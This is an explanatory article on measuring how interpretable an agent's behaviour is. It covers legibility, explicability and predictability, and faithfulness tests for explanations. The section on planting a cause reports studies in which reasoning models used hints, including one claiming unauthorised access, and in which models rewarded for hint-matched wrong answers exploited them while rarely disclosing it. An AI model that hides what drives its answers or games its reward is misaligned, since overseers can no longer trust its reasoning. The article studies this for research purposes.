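# Explanation Quality as a Measure of How Interpretable an Agent's Behaviour Is

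## What does it mean for an agent's behaviour to be interpretable?

In artificial intelligence, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a system does and why. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They argue that people need it when developers cannot specify a problem completely. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or fully define fair treatment, and an explanation can reveal what the specification leaves out. They think explanations are unnecessary when errors have only minor consequences or when long experience has given people reason to trust the system.

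Much of the research on interpretability concerns single decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or how to label an image. An agent, such as a delivery robot or a chess program, repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps its observations to actions. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining trained agents, defines a policy mathematically in the usual way, as a probability distribution over actions for each observation. One way to test whether people can understand an agent's behaviour is to generate explanations of it and score them. Whether such a score measures something about the agent or only about the explanation depends partly on what "interpretable" means.

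### Two warehouse robots

Suppose two robots carry parcels in the same warehouse. Robot A drives to the charger whenever its battery falls below 30 per cent, and at no other time. No short statement describes when Robot B recharges. Its policy, learned by trial and error, weighs the battery level against the hour, the length of the parcel queue, the distance to the charger and the last aisle it visited, and the weight of each factor depends on the others. Robot B may leave to charge at ten o'clock with 40 per cent left, but keep working at eleven with 25 per cent.

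An explainer is whatever produces an explanation. When a floor manager asks why a robot has stopped work, the explainer may be the robot itself, another program or an engineer. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is a self-explanation. The reader is the person or model that receives the explanation and then takes a test, for instance by guessing the robot's next move. Planning researchers use the term "observer" instead, since in their work the person often just watches. An observer can also be a language model, as in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). One prompt in that paper describes a robot that must carry a block to a spot five steps away by either a left or a right route. The robot has taken one step left, and the model must judge whether the rest of the plan is now predictable.

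### Three senses of the word

People use "interpretable" for a policy they can read, for behaviour they can follow, and for behaviour that becomes clear once someone explains it.

A policy is readable when a person can tell from its form what the agent will decide. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers agents that learn from reward and penalty, gives a set of rules or an equation as examples. Robot A's recharging rule fits on one line. Robot B's is too long for that, but an engineer could train a second, simpler policy, which the survey calls a surrogate, to imitate B and read that instead. The engineer would then understand the surrogate, but would be wrong about B wherever the two policies choose different actions.

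Reading a policy takes expertise and time, which a colleague on the warehouse floor may not have. Persiani and Hellström (2022) make this point in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, which proposes a way to adjust agents so that onlookers can tell what they are doing as they do it. An agent with a readable policy can still confuse onlookers. Someone who cannot see A's battery gauge, for example, sees no reason for it to turn away from a full rack of parcels. B might spend most of the day doing what any warehouse worker would expect, whatever goes on inside it.

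A short message can clear up the mystery about A. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on robots that plan around people, puts the effect of such messages in a formula. Let $I(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ be the interpretability of a plan $\pi$ to a person whose mental model of the robot is $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mu$ be a set of messages about the robot. The messages help if

$$I(\pi, \mathcal{M} + \mu) > I(\pi, \mathcal{M}).$$

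The plan is the same on both sides. Only the person's model of the robot has changed.

### Legibility, explicability and predictability

The most precise definitions of what it means for an observer to be able to follow an agent's behaviour come from robotics and planning, the study of how to choose sequences of actions that reach a goal.

Behaviour is legible if it reveals the agent's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use the example of a robot hand that reaches for a green object next to a red one. A direct reach is efficient, but for much of the way it could end at either object. If the hand bends away from the red object early on, the observer can tell sooner where it is going. Their model of the observer applies Bayes' rule to each candidate goal $G$, given the stretch of path $\xi$ seen so far:

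$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G).$$

The observer expects roughly efficient movement, so a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, such as its length. A bend to the right counts against the left-hand object because it would be a wasteful way to get there. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the resulting score for a whole movement of duration $T$ with true goal $g^*$:

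$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}.$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger at the start, so a path scores close to 1 when the observer settles on the right goal almost at once.

Behaviour is explicable if it matches what the observer expected. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* the score of a plan $\pi$ depends on its distance $\mathcal{D}$ from the nearest plan in the set $\Pi$ that the observer would have expected, given the observer's model $\mathcal{M}_h^R$ of the robot:

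$$E(\pi, \mathcal{M}_h^R) \propto \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \; -\mathcal{D}(\pi, \pi', \mathcal{M}_h^R).$$

The distance might be the extra cost of the robot's plan or the number of actions that differ. The proportionality sign is used loosely to mean any score that falls as the distance grows.

Behaviour is predictable if the observer can guess the rest of the plan. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the $t$-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the starting state $S$ and the goal $G$, and has seen the first $t$ actions, correctly infers all the others:

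$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

One of their layouts has five targets for a robot to visit. The shortest tour begins at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three is unclear. A tour that begins at target 1 is longer, but it leaves little doubt that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow in that order. In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit up to two targets and then clicked on the remaining ones in the order they expected. They predicted the order significantly better when the robot had planned for predictability, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the computed probabilities. These results are good evidence for the formula on short tours, where nearly everyone expects the shortest route, but they may not generalize to tasks where people's expectations differ more.

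Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, use a small grid to show that behaviour can have one of these properties without another. If several routes to a goal are equally short, each is explicable because the observer would accept any of them as normal, but the observer cannot predict which one the robot will take. An odd first move may make the whole plan inexplicable but leave only one way to finish, so that the rest is predictable. If the warehouse charger stands beside the packing station, an onlooker who knew Robot A's destination would expect its straight run to the charger, but the run is hardly legible until the last few metres.

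Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion that matches expectation "predictable", while later authors call it "explicable". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" for the capacity to represent an AI agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that people can understand. This sense is much closer to explanation than to revealing a goal through movement.

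### The observer in the formulas

*BXRL* defines a behaviour measure as any function from a policy to a single number, with the environment fixed. One example is how often robot A recharges in a shift, which does not depend on an observer. Legibility, explicability and predictability also depend on the observer's model of the robot. If a new floor manager replaces the old one as the observer, all three can change even though the policy stays the same.

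The observer's model may also be wrong. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a planner must calculate legibility using that model, including its mistakes, so it needs an estimate of the observer's model of the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues add that the result depends on what the observer can see and how well they can plan. They also suspect that people get used to a robot's quirks, which would make its behaviour more explicable over months even if the robot didn't change.

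Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, bring the three measures into one framework. Their observer holds a set of hypotheses, or models $\mathcal{M}$, about the robot and updates them on the behaviour $\hat\tau$ seen so far. One hypothesis, $\mathcal{M}^0$, is an unknown model. It stands for the possibility that the robot is broken or is doing something the observer has not thought of, and it gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. Explicability is then the total probability of everything except the unknown model:

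$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\tau) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{M} \neq \mathcal{M}^0} P(\mathcal{M} \mid \hat\tau).$$

Legibility is the same sum, taken only over models that have the robot's true goal (or share whatever other feature the robot is meant to convey). Predictability is the probability the observer assigns to the robot's actual continuation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect of including the unknown model. An onlooker thinks robot A is heading for the charger (probability 0.45), the packing station (0.45) or somewhere unknown (0.10). A then takes a long detour. The probability of that detour is 0.004 if A is going to the charger, 0.0001 if it is going to the packing station, and 0.05 under the unknown model. Without the unknown model, the detour raises the charger's probability to about 98 per cent. With it, the charger's probability falls to 26 per cent and that of "somewhere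 unknown" rises to 73 per cent. The detour is therefore both inexplicable and illegible. On this account, low explicability also means low legibility, because legibility adds up only some of the probabilities that make up explicability.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. On one map, the robot took a detour that made the mail unreachable, so under the older definition the detour would be strong evidence for coffee. Of 30 people, 27 answered that the robot was fetching neither. On a map with a more ordinary path, 28 of 31 correctly named coffee. The researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and had drawn a plant and a bin in the scene. The result shows how much doubt can reduce legibility, but not how often people have such doubts in a real office.

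By the Bayesian account, a detour should surprise people more when the robot has passed up more routes that were better than the one it took. A further experiment tested this by asking twenty-two participants to rate a similar detour on two maps, from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average was 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other. The difference is in the predicted direction, but both the difference and the sample are small.

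An observer can find an agent's behaviour explicable even when their beliefs about the agent are wrong. Suppose a manager believes that robot B charges on the hour, and happens to see it do so three times. The manager will find B perfectly explicable despite having misunderstood it. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that observers cannot tell, from their own perspective, whether an agent's behaviour is leading them to a true or false conclusion.

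### What can be good about an explanation

Suppose a supervisor watches robot A for a week and tells a new colleague, "It recharges after about forty deliveries." In this warehouse, forty deliveries usually drain a full battery to 30 per cent.

The sentence is plausible, meaning that it sounds convincing, but it is not faithful, because nothing in A's policy counts deliveries. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate. Their example is a text generator that learns from sample explanations, then produces its own for a model's decisions. Its explanations may be plausible, but nothing in its training ensures that they are faithful.

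Anyone can settle the matter for robot A by looking up its rule, but most learned policies can't be checked this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they judge faithfulness by indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. Many of these tests use a counterfactual, an altered version of a situation, to see whether the agent's action changes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a bank's system that refuses a loan for lack of collateral. If that was the real reason, the decision should change once the applicant provides some. Similarly, a technician could test robot A by swapping in a fresh battery after the thirtieth delivery. A would keep working past the fortieth, contrary to the supervisor's account.

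On an ordinary day, though, the supervisor's sentence helps a reader predict what the agent will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds a test of faithfulness on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The supervisor's sentence would pass this test if the related inputs were other normal shifts and fail if they were shifts with swapped batteries.

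Usefulness is how much an explanation helps a person do something, such as find a fault or choose between agents, and it depends on the task. A planner who wants to keep the charger free at the right times can use the forty-delivery rule. But a technician who used the same rule to work out why A has begun to leave after twenty-five deliveries would look for a faulty counter, when the problem is a worn battery.

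The sentence also has low coverage, meaning that it addresses only a small share of the agent's behaviour. It leaves out which parcels A picks up first, which aisles it uses and how it gives way to people. The true rule about the 30 per cent threshold omits all of this too, so an explanation can be completely faithful and still leave most of an agent's behaviour unexplained.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels. At the most demanding level, experts use the explanations in a real task, such as diagnosing patients. At the second, ordinary people do a simplified task: they choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The least demanding level involves no people. It measures a proxy, such as how few features a model uses, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have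 linked that proxy to human understanding.

### From the explanation to the agent

From a good result at any of these levels, one might infer that the agent's behaviour is interpretable because someone can produce good explanations of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a common version of this inference, in which researchers show that a system is useful in some application and conclude that "it must be somehow interpretable". They define interpretability as the ability to explain, which nearly makes the inference true by definition. Their definition doesn't specify whether this ability belongs to the agent or to whoever explains its behaviour.

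An explanation's score depends on the agent, the explainer, the reader and the test situations. If the supervisor had spent the week watching robot B, a one-sentence explanation would probably have been less useful. An engineer with access to A's code would have named the battery threshold instead of the delivery count. A colleague who had worked beside A for a year would have learned little from either explanation. In a test with worn batteries, the engineer's explanation would have scored higher than the supervisor's.

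## How can an explanation be tested for faithfulness to the agent?

Researchers cannot look up the causes of most trained agents' behaviour the way they could for robot A, so they have no answer key to check an explanation against. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares several faithfulness measures and therefore treats them all as proxies. Some researchers have built test sets that include an answer key, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that such a key holds only for the tasks and interventions that produced it.

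Researchers test for results they would expect if an explanation were faithful. They may plant a cause of the agent's behaviour and check whether the explanation mentions it. They may change something described as important in the explanation and run the agent again to see whether its behaviour changes. They may also hide the agent's action and check whether a reader can recover it from the explanation.

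### Planting a cause

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and people often read this text as the model's explanation of its answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another placed the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. A third was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, which gave the answer and let the model decide whether to use it. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint was probably the cause, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

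*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the score as a fraction. For question $i$, let $h_i$ be the hinted answer, $a_i$ the model's answer without the hint, $a'_i$ its answer with the hint, and $E'_i$ the explanation that accompanies $a'_i$. The score is

$$\frac{\#\{i : a_i \neq h_i,\; a'_i = h_i,\; E'_i \text{ credits the hint}\}}{\#\{i : a_i \neq h_i,\; a'_i = h_i\}}.$$

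Questions on which the model did not switch to the hinted answer drop out of both counts.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the remaining cases and R1 in 39 per cent. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude did so 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

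Anthropic notes that exam questions do not normally come with hints, and that these questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it relies on.

More recent models differ widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 models with publicly available weights, and the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

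The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought, all from cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. A keyword search classed 74.4 per cent of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to catch what the keywords missed raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7 per cent as faithful. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet. DeepSeek R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study, but 94.8 per cent with Young's panel and 74.8 per cent with Sonnet, although the two studies also used different prompts and versions of the model.

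An explanation can also omit a cause without misstating anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A language model's computation is spread across the whole network, and any account of it in ordinary sentences must leave most of it out. An explanation that leaves out the hint may still give true reasons, so a score of 25 per cent does not necessarily mean that 75 per cent of the explanations are false. But the omission is still a failure if the explanation is meant to show whether the model used information it should not have used.

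### Editing the situation and rerunning the agent

Hint tests cover only the causes a researcher thought to plant. A researcher can test the causes an explanation names by altering them and seeing whether the agent acts differently. For example, a technician could swap robot A's battery.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea both to improve explanations and to score them. Its agents play Crafter, a two-dimensional, Minecraft-like survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards. One earns extra reward for progress towards diamonds, one for a large inventory, and the third, Pacifist, loses reward when it attacks monsters. Two of these policies can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so an explanation that makes sense for the game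 may still be wrong about the policy. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent did something, eleven what it would do if something changed, ten when it would take a certain action, such as sleeping, and ten what it plans to do.

The explainer is a language model, Qwen3-32B, with four tools. One tool estimates how much each feature of the state contributed to the action, and another picks out important moments from the game so far. Both rely on approximations and can mislead. The other two tools run the policy itself. One shows what the policy does in a state that the explainer has edited, and the other searches for edits that change the policy's action.

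The explainer drafts an answer using all four tools. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones, using only the tools that run the policy and at most three calls per claim. Suppose the draft states that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. The explainer can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, this counts against the claim, and the explainer deletes or rewrites it. It keeps claims that pass, and if a test is inconclusive, it drops the claim or words it as uncertain.

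The scoring works in much the same way. Another instance of Qwen3-32B acts as the reader. It takes the finished explanation and writes five predictions, each consisting of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state and the action that should follow. If the explanation states that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high, the reader might lower its health and predict a step to the left. The researchers then run the policy $\pi$ on each edited state $s'_i$ and compare its action with the predicted action $\hat a_i$. The faithfulness of explanation $E$ is the share of correct predictions:

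$$F(E) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s'_i) = \hat a_i\big].$$

The reader chooses the tests, but a prediction is right only if it matches what the policy does. Kim and colleagues also had the language model rate each explanation's fluency from 0 to 1.

| Explainer | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.26 | 0.20 |
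| Language model with tools, draft left as it was | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Language model with tools, draft reconsidered but not tested | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Language model with tools, claims verified | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The language model without tools wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but only about one in seven of the predictions drawn from them came true. Giving the explainer tools or asking it to reconsider its draft hardly helped. Only testing the claims made a large difference. When Kim and colleagues scored three versions based on identical drafts, the version with tested claims scored 0.22 higher on average than the one that was only reconsidered, and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

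This is strong evidence that running the policy improves explanations more than rewriting them does, but weaker evidence about the size of the improvement. The explainer checks its claims by editing states, which is also how the reader tests them, so part of the gain may be specific to this kind of test. The study did not include an explainer that ran the policy equally often without aiming at particular claims. The score also depends on the reader. The same verified explanations scored 0.40 in a second round of evaluation and 0.28 when a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was the reader, though they scored higher than the alternatives both times. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether a person would predict the agent better after reading a verified explanation.

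Kim and colleagues caution that the test varies between explanations, because the reader derives its predictions from the explanation being tested. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may lead to easier predictions than one that describes a whole strategy. The researchers therefore report a rating of informativeness alongside faithfulness. The verified explanations scored 0.90 for informativeness and those of the language model without tools scored 0.85, which suggests that verification did not raise faithfulness by making the explanations less informative. They also warn against reading 0.46 as the share of true statements in an explanation. A reader might correctly infer that the agent will stop attacking but still lose the point by predicting a step left when the agent steps right. Scores would be easier to compare if every explanation were tested on the same fixed set of states.

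They chose a game with unusual policies because more familiar tasks can hide the difference between explaining a model and knowing the subject. They also tested explanations of classifiers that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk from a table of personal data. A prediction counted as correct if an edit moved the classifier's output in the predicted direction, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for verified explanations, although it could not query the classifiers. It could do this because the classifiers had learned roughly what anyone would expect, such as that high glucose points to diabetes.

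To check this, the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature (glucose, the number of prior crimes or the loan amount) from its data and retrained it. General knowledge would still suggest that feature, but the classifier could no longer use it. The score of the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text, while the verified explanations stayed at about 0.7. Most of the drop came from the reoffending data, and the score rose on the diabetes data. The experiment therefore shows that prior knowledge can inflate a faithfulness score, but not by how much in general.

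### Recovering the action from the explanation

In chess, a researcher can separate knowledge of the game from knowledge of the agent, because the agent's move often differs from the best move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) asked language models to choose and explain moves in 200 Lichess endgame puzzles, each with a known solution. The main analysis used GPT-4.1-mini, which seldom found the solution. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of moves from its explanations, since "I moved the king to e6" identifies the move without explaining it. A reader, also a language model, then saw the position and the edited explanation and had to name the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

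If the explanations reflect GPT-4.1-mini's choices, a reader should be able to use them to identify the move it played, even when that move was bad. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the reader, it identified the move played from 38–40 per cent of the explanations, depending on the style Parfenova had asked for, but the best move from only 6–9 per cent. The explanations were therefore a better guide to the model's choices than to good play.

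But the reader might have found the same move without any explanation, particularly if the reader was the same model that had played the move. Parfenova checked this on 50 of the puzzles with two other readers. Llama-3.3-70B named the move played in 4.7 per cent of cases when it saw only the board, 7.3 per cent when it also had the edited explanation, and 68 per cent when it had the explanation with the moves left in. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.7, 2.0 and 73.7 per cent. The small gains from the edited explanations could be due to chance. Both readers often named no move, which counted as a failure and lowered their scores. Since Parfenova ran these controls only on Llama and Qwen, they do not show how much of GPT-4.1-mini's 38 to 40 per cent came from the board alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduces a measure, normalized simulatability gain, that is also based on comparison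 with a reader who lacks the explanation.

Lightly editing the text to remove moves leaves clues behind. More than half of the explanations that Parfenova sampled still contained words about promoting a pawn. But a heavier edit can delete real reasons along with the clues.

Explanations that used familiar chess vocabulary were easier to decode, but the moves they explained were not much better. In pawn endings, the reader recovered the model's move from 55 per cent of explanations that mentioned a standard idea for such positions and from 26 per cent of those that did not. The moves were correct in 14 per cent of cases with such a mention and 11 per cent without. Even an explanation that lets the reader recover the move may not be faithful. A model could pick a move for one reason and then write a different, coherent argument that leads the reader to the same move. Recovery shows that the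 explanation fits the action, which a faithful explanation must do, but a rationalisation can also fit the action.

### Why faithfulness measures disagree

Different faithfulness tests often give different results for the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such tests to explanations that four language models gave for their answers to commonsense questions. On average, the tests disagreed on 48 per cent of the explanations, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

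Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on chains of thought that had failed a hint test. In the first, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. In the second, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failed chains of thought that could be tested by unlearning passed that test. The language model used to judge whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint made many mistakes, but the results held when the researchers kept only chains that contained no hint words.

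They also measured how a hint can act through text that never mentions it. Let $x$ be a question without the hint, $c$ the chain of thought that the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the chain it writes when the hint is present. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,\big].$$

The question is the same in both terms and contains no hint, so any difference comes from the chain of thought. When the hint was the Stanford professor's opinion, the effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models in the main experiment. So the chain of thought helped produce the answer, rather than only justifying it afterwards. But someone reading the chain of thought would not learn that the professor's opinion had shaped it.

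Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why better measurement will not remove such conflicts. They study explanations that name the important features of an input or give each feature a number. Let $s(x)$ be the strength of the model's support for its decision on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation names. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them removed. Two common measures are

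$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Sufficiency should be low, because the named features ought to support the decision by themselves, and comprehensiveness should be high, because the decision ought to lose support without them. A third measure, infidelity, applies when the explanation gives each feature a number that predicts how far support will fall if that feature changes. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions, so it should also be low.

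Their worked example has four unnamed features, which could stand for the battery level, the hour, the parcel queue and the distance to the charger in robot B's decision to recharge. Support for the decision is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations give the features different numbers, and so differ in which two they rank highest:

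| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and hour | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Hour and queue | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Queue and distance | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The one that ranks battery and hour highest exactly predicts the effect of changing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But battery and hour alone give a support of only 1, and the decision needs the other features too. The queue and the distance each seem unimportant when removed alone, but removing both lowers the support by 19. The measures disagree because the features interact and each measure tests a different combination of them.

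Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such an explanation is ambiguous. "Battery and hour" could mean that the decision depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that they have the largest individual effects. Someone must choose one of these readings before a measure can test the explanation, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send to people whose loan applications they reject, stating the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. One proposed method divides joint effects equally, so the two interacting factors get 2 points each. A notice with room for two reasons would then name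 missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would take 4 points off the score, more than correcting either factor in the notice. So even if the equal division fairly describes how the score arose, an applicant whose credit use had been misreported would have no reason to check it.

### Agents that answer differently from run to run

All of these tests compare what an agent does in two or more runs, which is a problem if the agent can act differently in the same situation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that many faithfulness tests treat a single run as conclusive, although a language model can give different answers, with different explanations, to the same prompt.

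The resulting error can be large. Suppose that in one situation an agent recharges in 60 per cent of runs and keeps working in the rest. A researcher edits a detail that has no effect on this choice and runs the agent once before and once after the edit. The two actions will differ with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, so the irrelevant detail will look like a cause almost half the time. In a hint test, a model may switch to the hinted answer by chance and then fail for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

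Repeated sampling deals with most of this. If the researcher runs the agent 100 times before the edit and 100 times after, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a drop from 60 to 20 per cent would stand out clearly. The explanation should also meet a more suitable standard, which is to predict how often the agent acts in a certain way, because a policy that assigns probabilities to actions specifies how often each one occurs. Many studies avoid the issue by making the model always choose its most probable next word, as Young did in both studies. This removes most of the variation, but the result then describes only one of the answers the model might have given.

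Explanations need repeated sampling too. Kim and colleagues had each explainer answer every Crafter question three times, and the average score for verified explanations varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, far less than its lead over the others. Zaman and Srivastava went further and drew 128 samples per question. If $n$ of the samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

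$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which they average over questions. For the model gemma-3-4b-it and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. They take the rise as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete, since a model that could not report the hint would not begin to do so with more attempts.

The measure shows that a model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. If 16 out of 128 samples mention the hint, faithful@16 is about 0.90, but a person who receives one explanation has a 12.5 per cent chance of learning about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that they are picking out lucky runs. They reply that luck should have produced similar growth in faithful@$k$ for every hint, but it hardly rose for some other hints, such as black squares that marked the suggested option. However, faithful@$k$ would also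 hardly rise if a model mentioned the squares in one run out of a thousand. The average over samples is the better figure for judging the explanations that people receive.

Running a test more times does not correct for a poorly chosen edit. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and that a model may still label a review as positive or negative after a researcher deletes every word that expresses an opinion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises earlier tests for inserting random words, which produces text unlike what the model normally receives. In such cases, repeated sampling gives a precise estimate of how the model responds to strange input, which may have little to do with why it acted as it did on the original.

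## How is the predictive value of an explanation measured?

The predictive value of an explanation is how much it improves a reader's predictions of what the agent will do. An explanation often reveals the action it explains, as the chess explanations did, so researchers test the reader on counterfactual situations instead. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader who has the explanation predicts the agent's behaviour in those situations.

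*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses the example of a language model that diagnoses heart disease. The model reads a patient's description, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. The researchers then pick a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. A reader, in this case another language model, sees both descriptions and the answer for the first patient, and predicts what the model will answer for the second, whether or not that answer is the correct diagnosis. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the model on the second patient and compare both predictions with its answer.

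### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this test for explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would infer that the model also thinks penguins can fly. If the model then answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The test excludes questions such as whether bats can fly, because the reader can't infer the model's answer from the explanation.

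Let $C^*$ be the set of counterfactuals for which the reader can infer an answer from the explanation $e$. For a counterfactual $x'$ in this set, $h_e(x')$ is the inferred answer and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of inferred answers that turn out to be right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\big].$$

Generality is how varied these counterfactuals are. If $\alpha(x', x'')$ is the similarity of two of them, such as the share of words they have in common, then

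$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|\,(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x', x'').$$

"All birds can fly" bears on a wider range of questions than "eagles can fly", so it is more general.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote ten counterfactuals for each explanation, and three people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each counterfactual. Average precision was between 77 and 84 per cent, depending on the model and whether it explained its answer before or after giving it. In one mismatch, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

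Explanations that people rated as more plausible were no more precise. The correlation between plausibility ratings and precision was about 0.02, although different people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of about 0.38. Generality and precision were also unrelated, so an explanation that applies to many questions may still imply the wrong answers to them.

Judges did not always agree on what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to conclude that a monkey would not outlive a human. Some judges thought this showed how the model would answer the question of whether turtles can outlive sharks. Others thought it implied nothing about that question, because it did not give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

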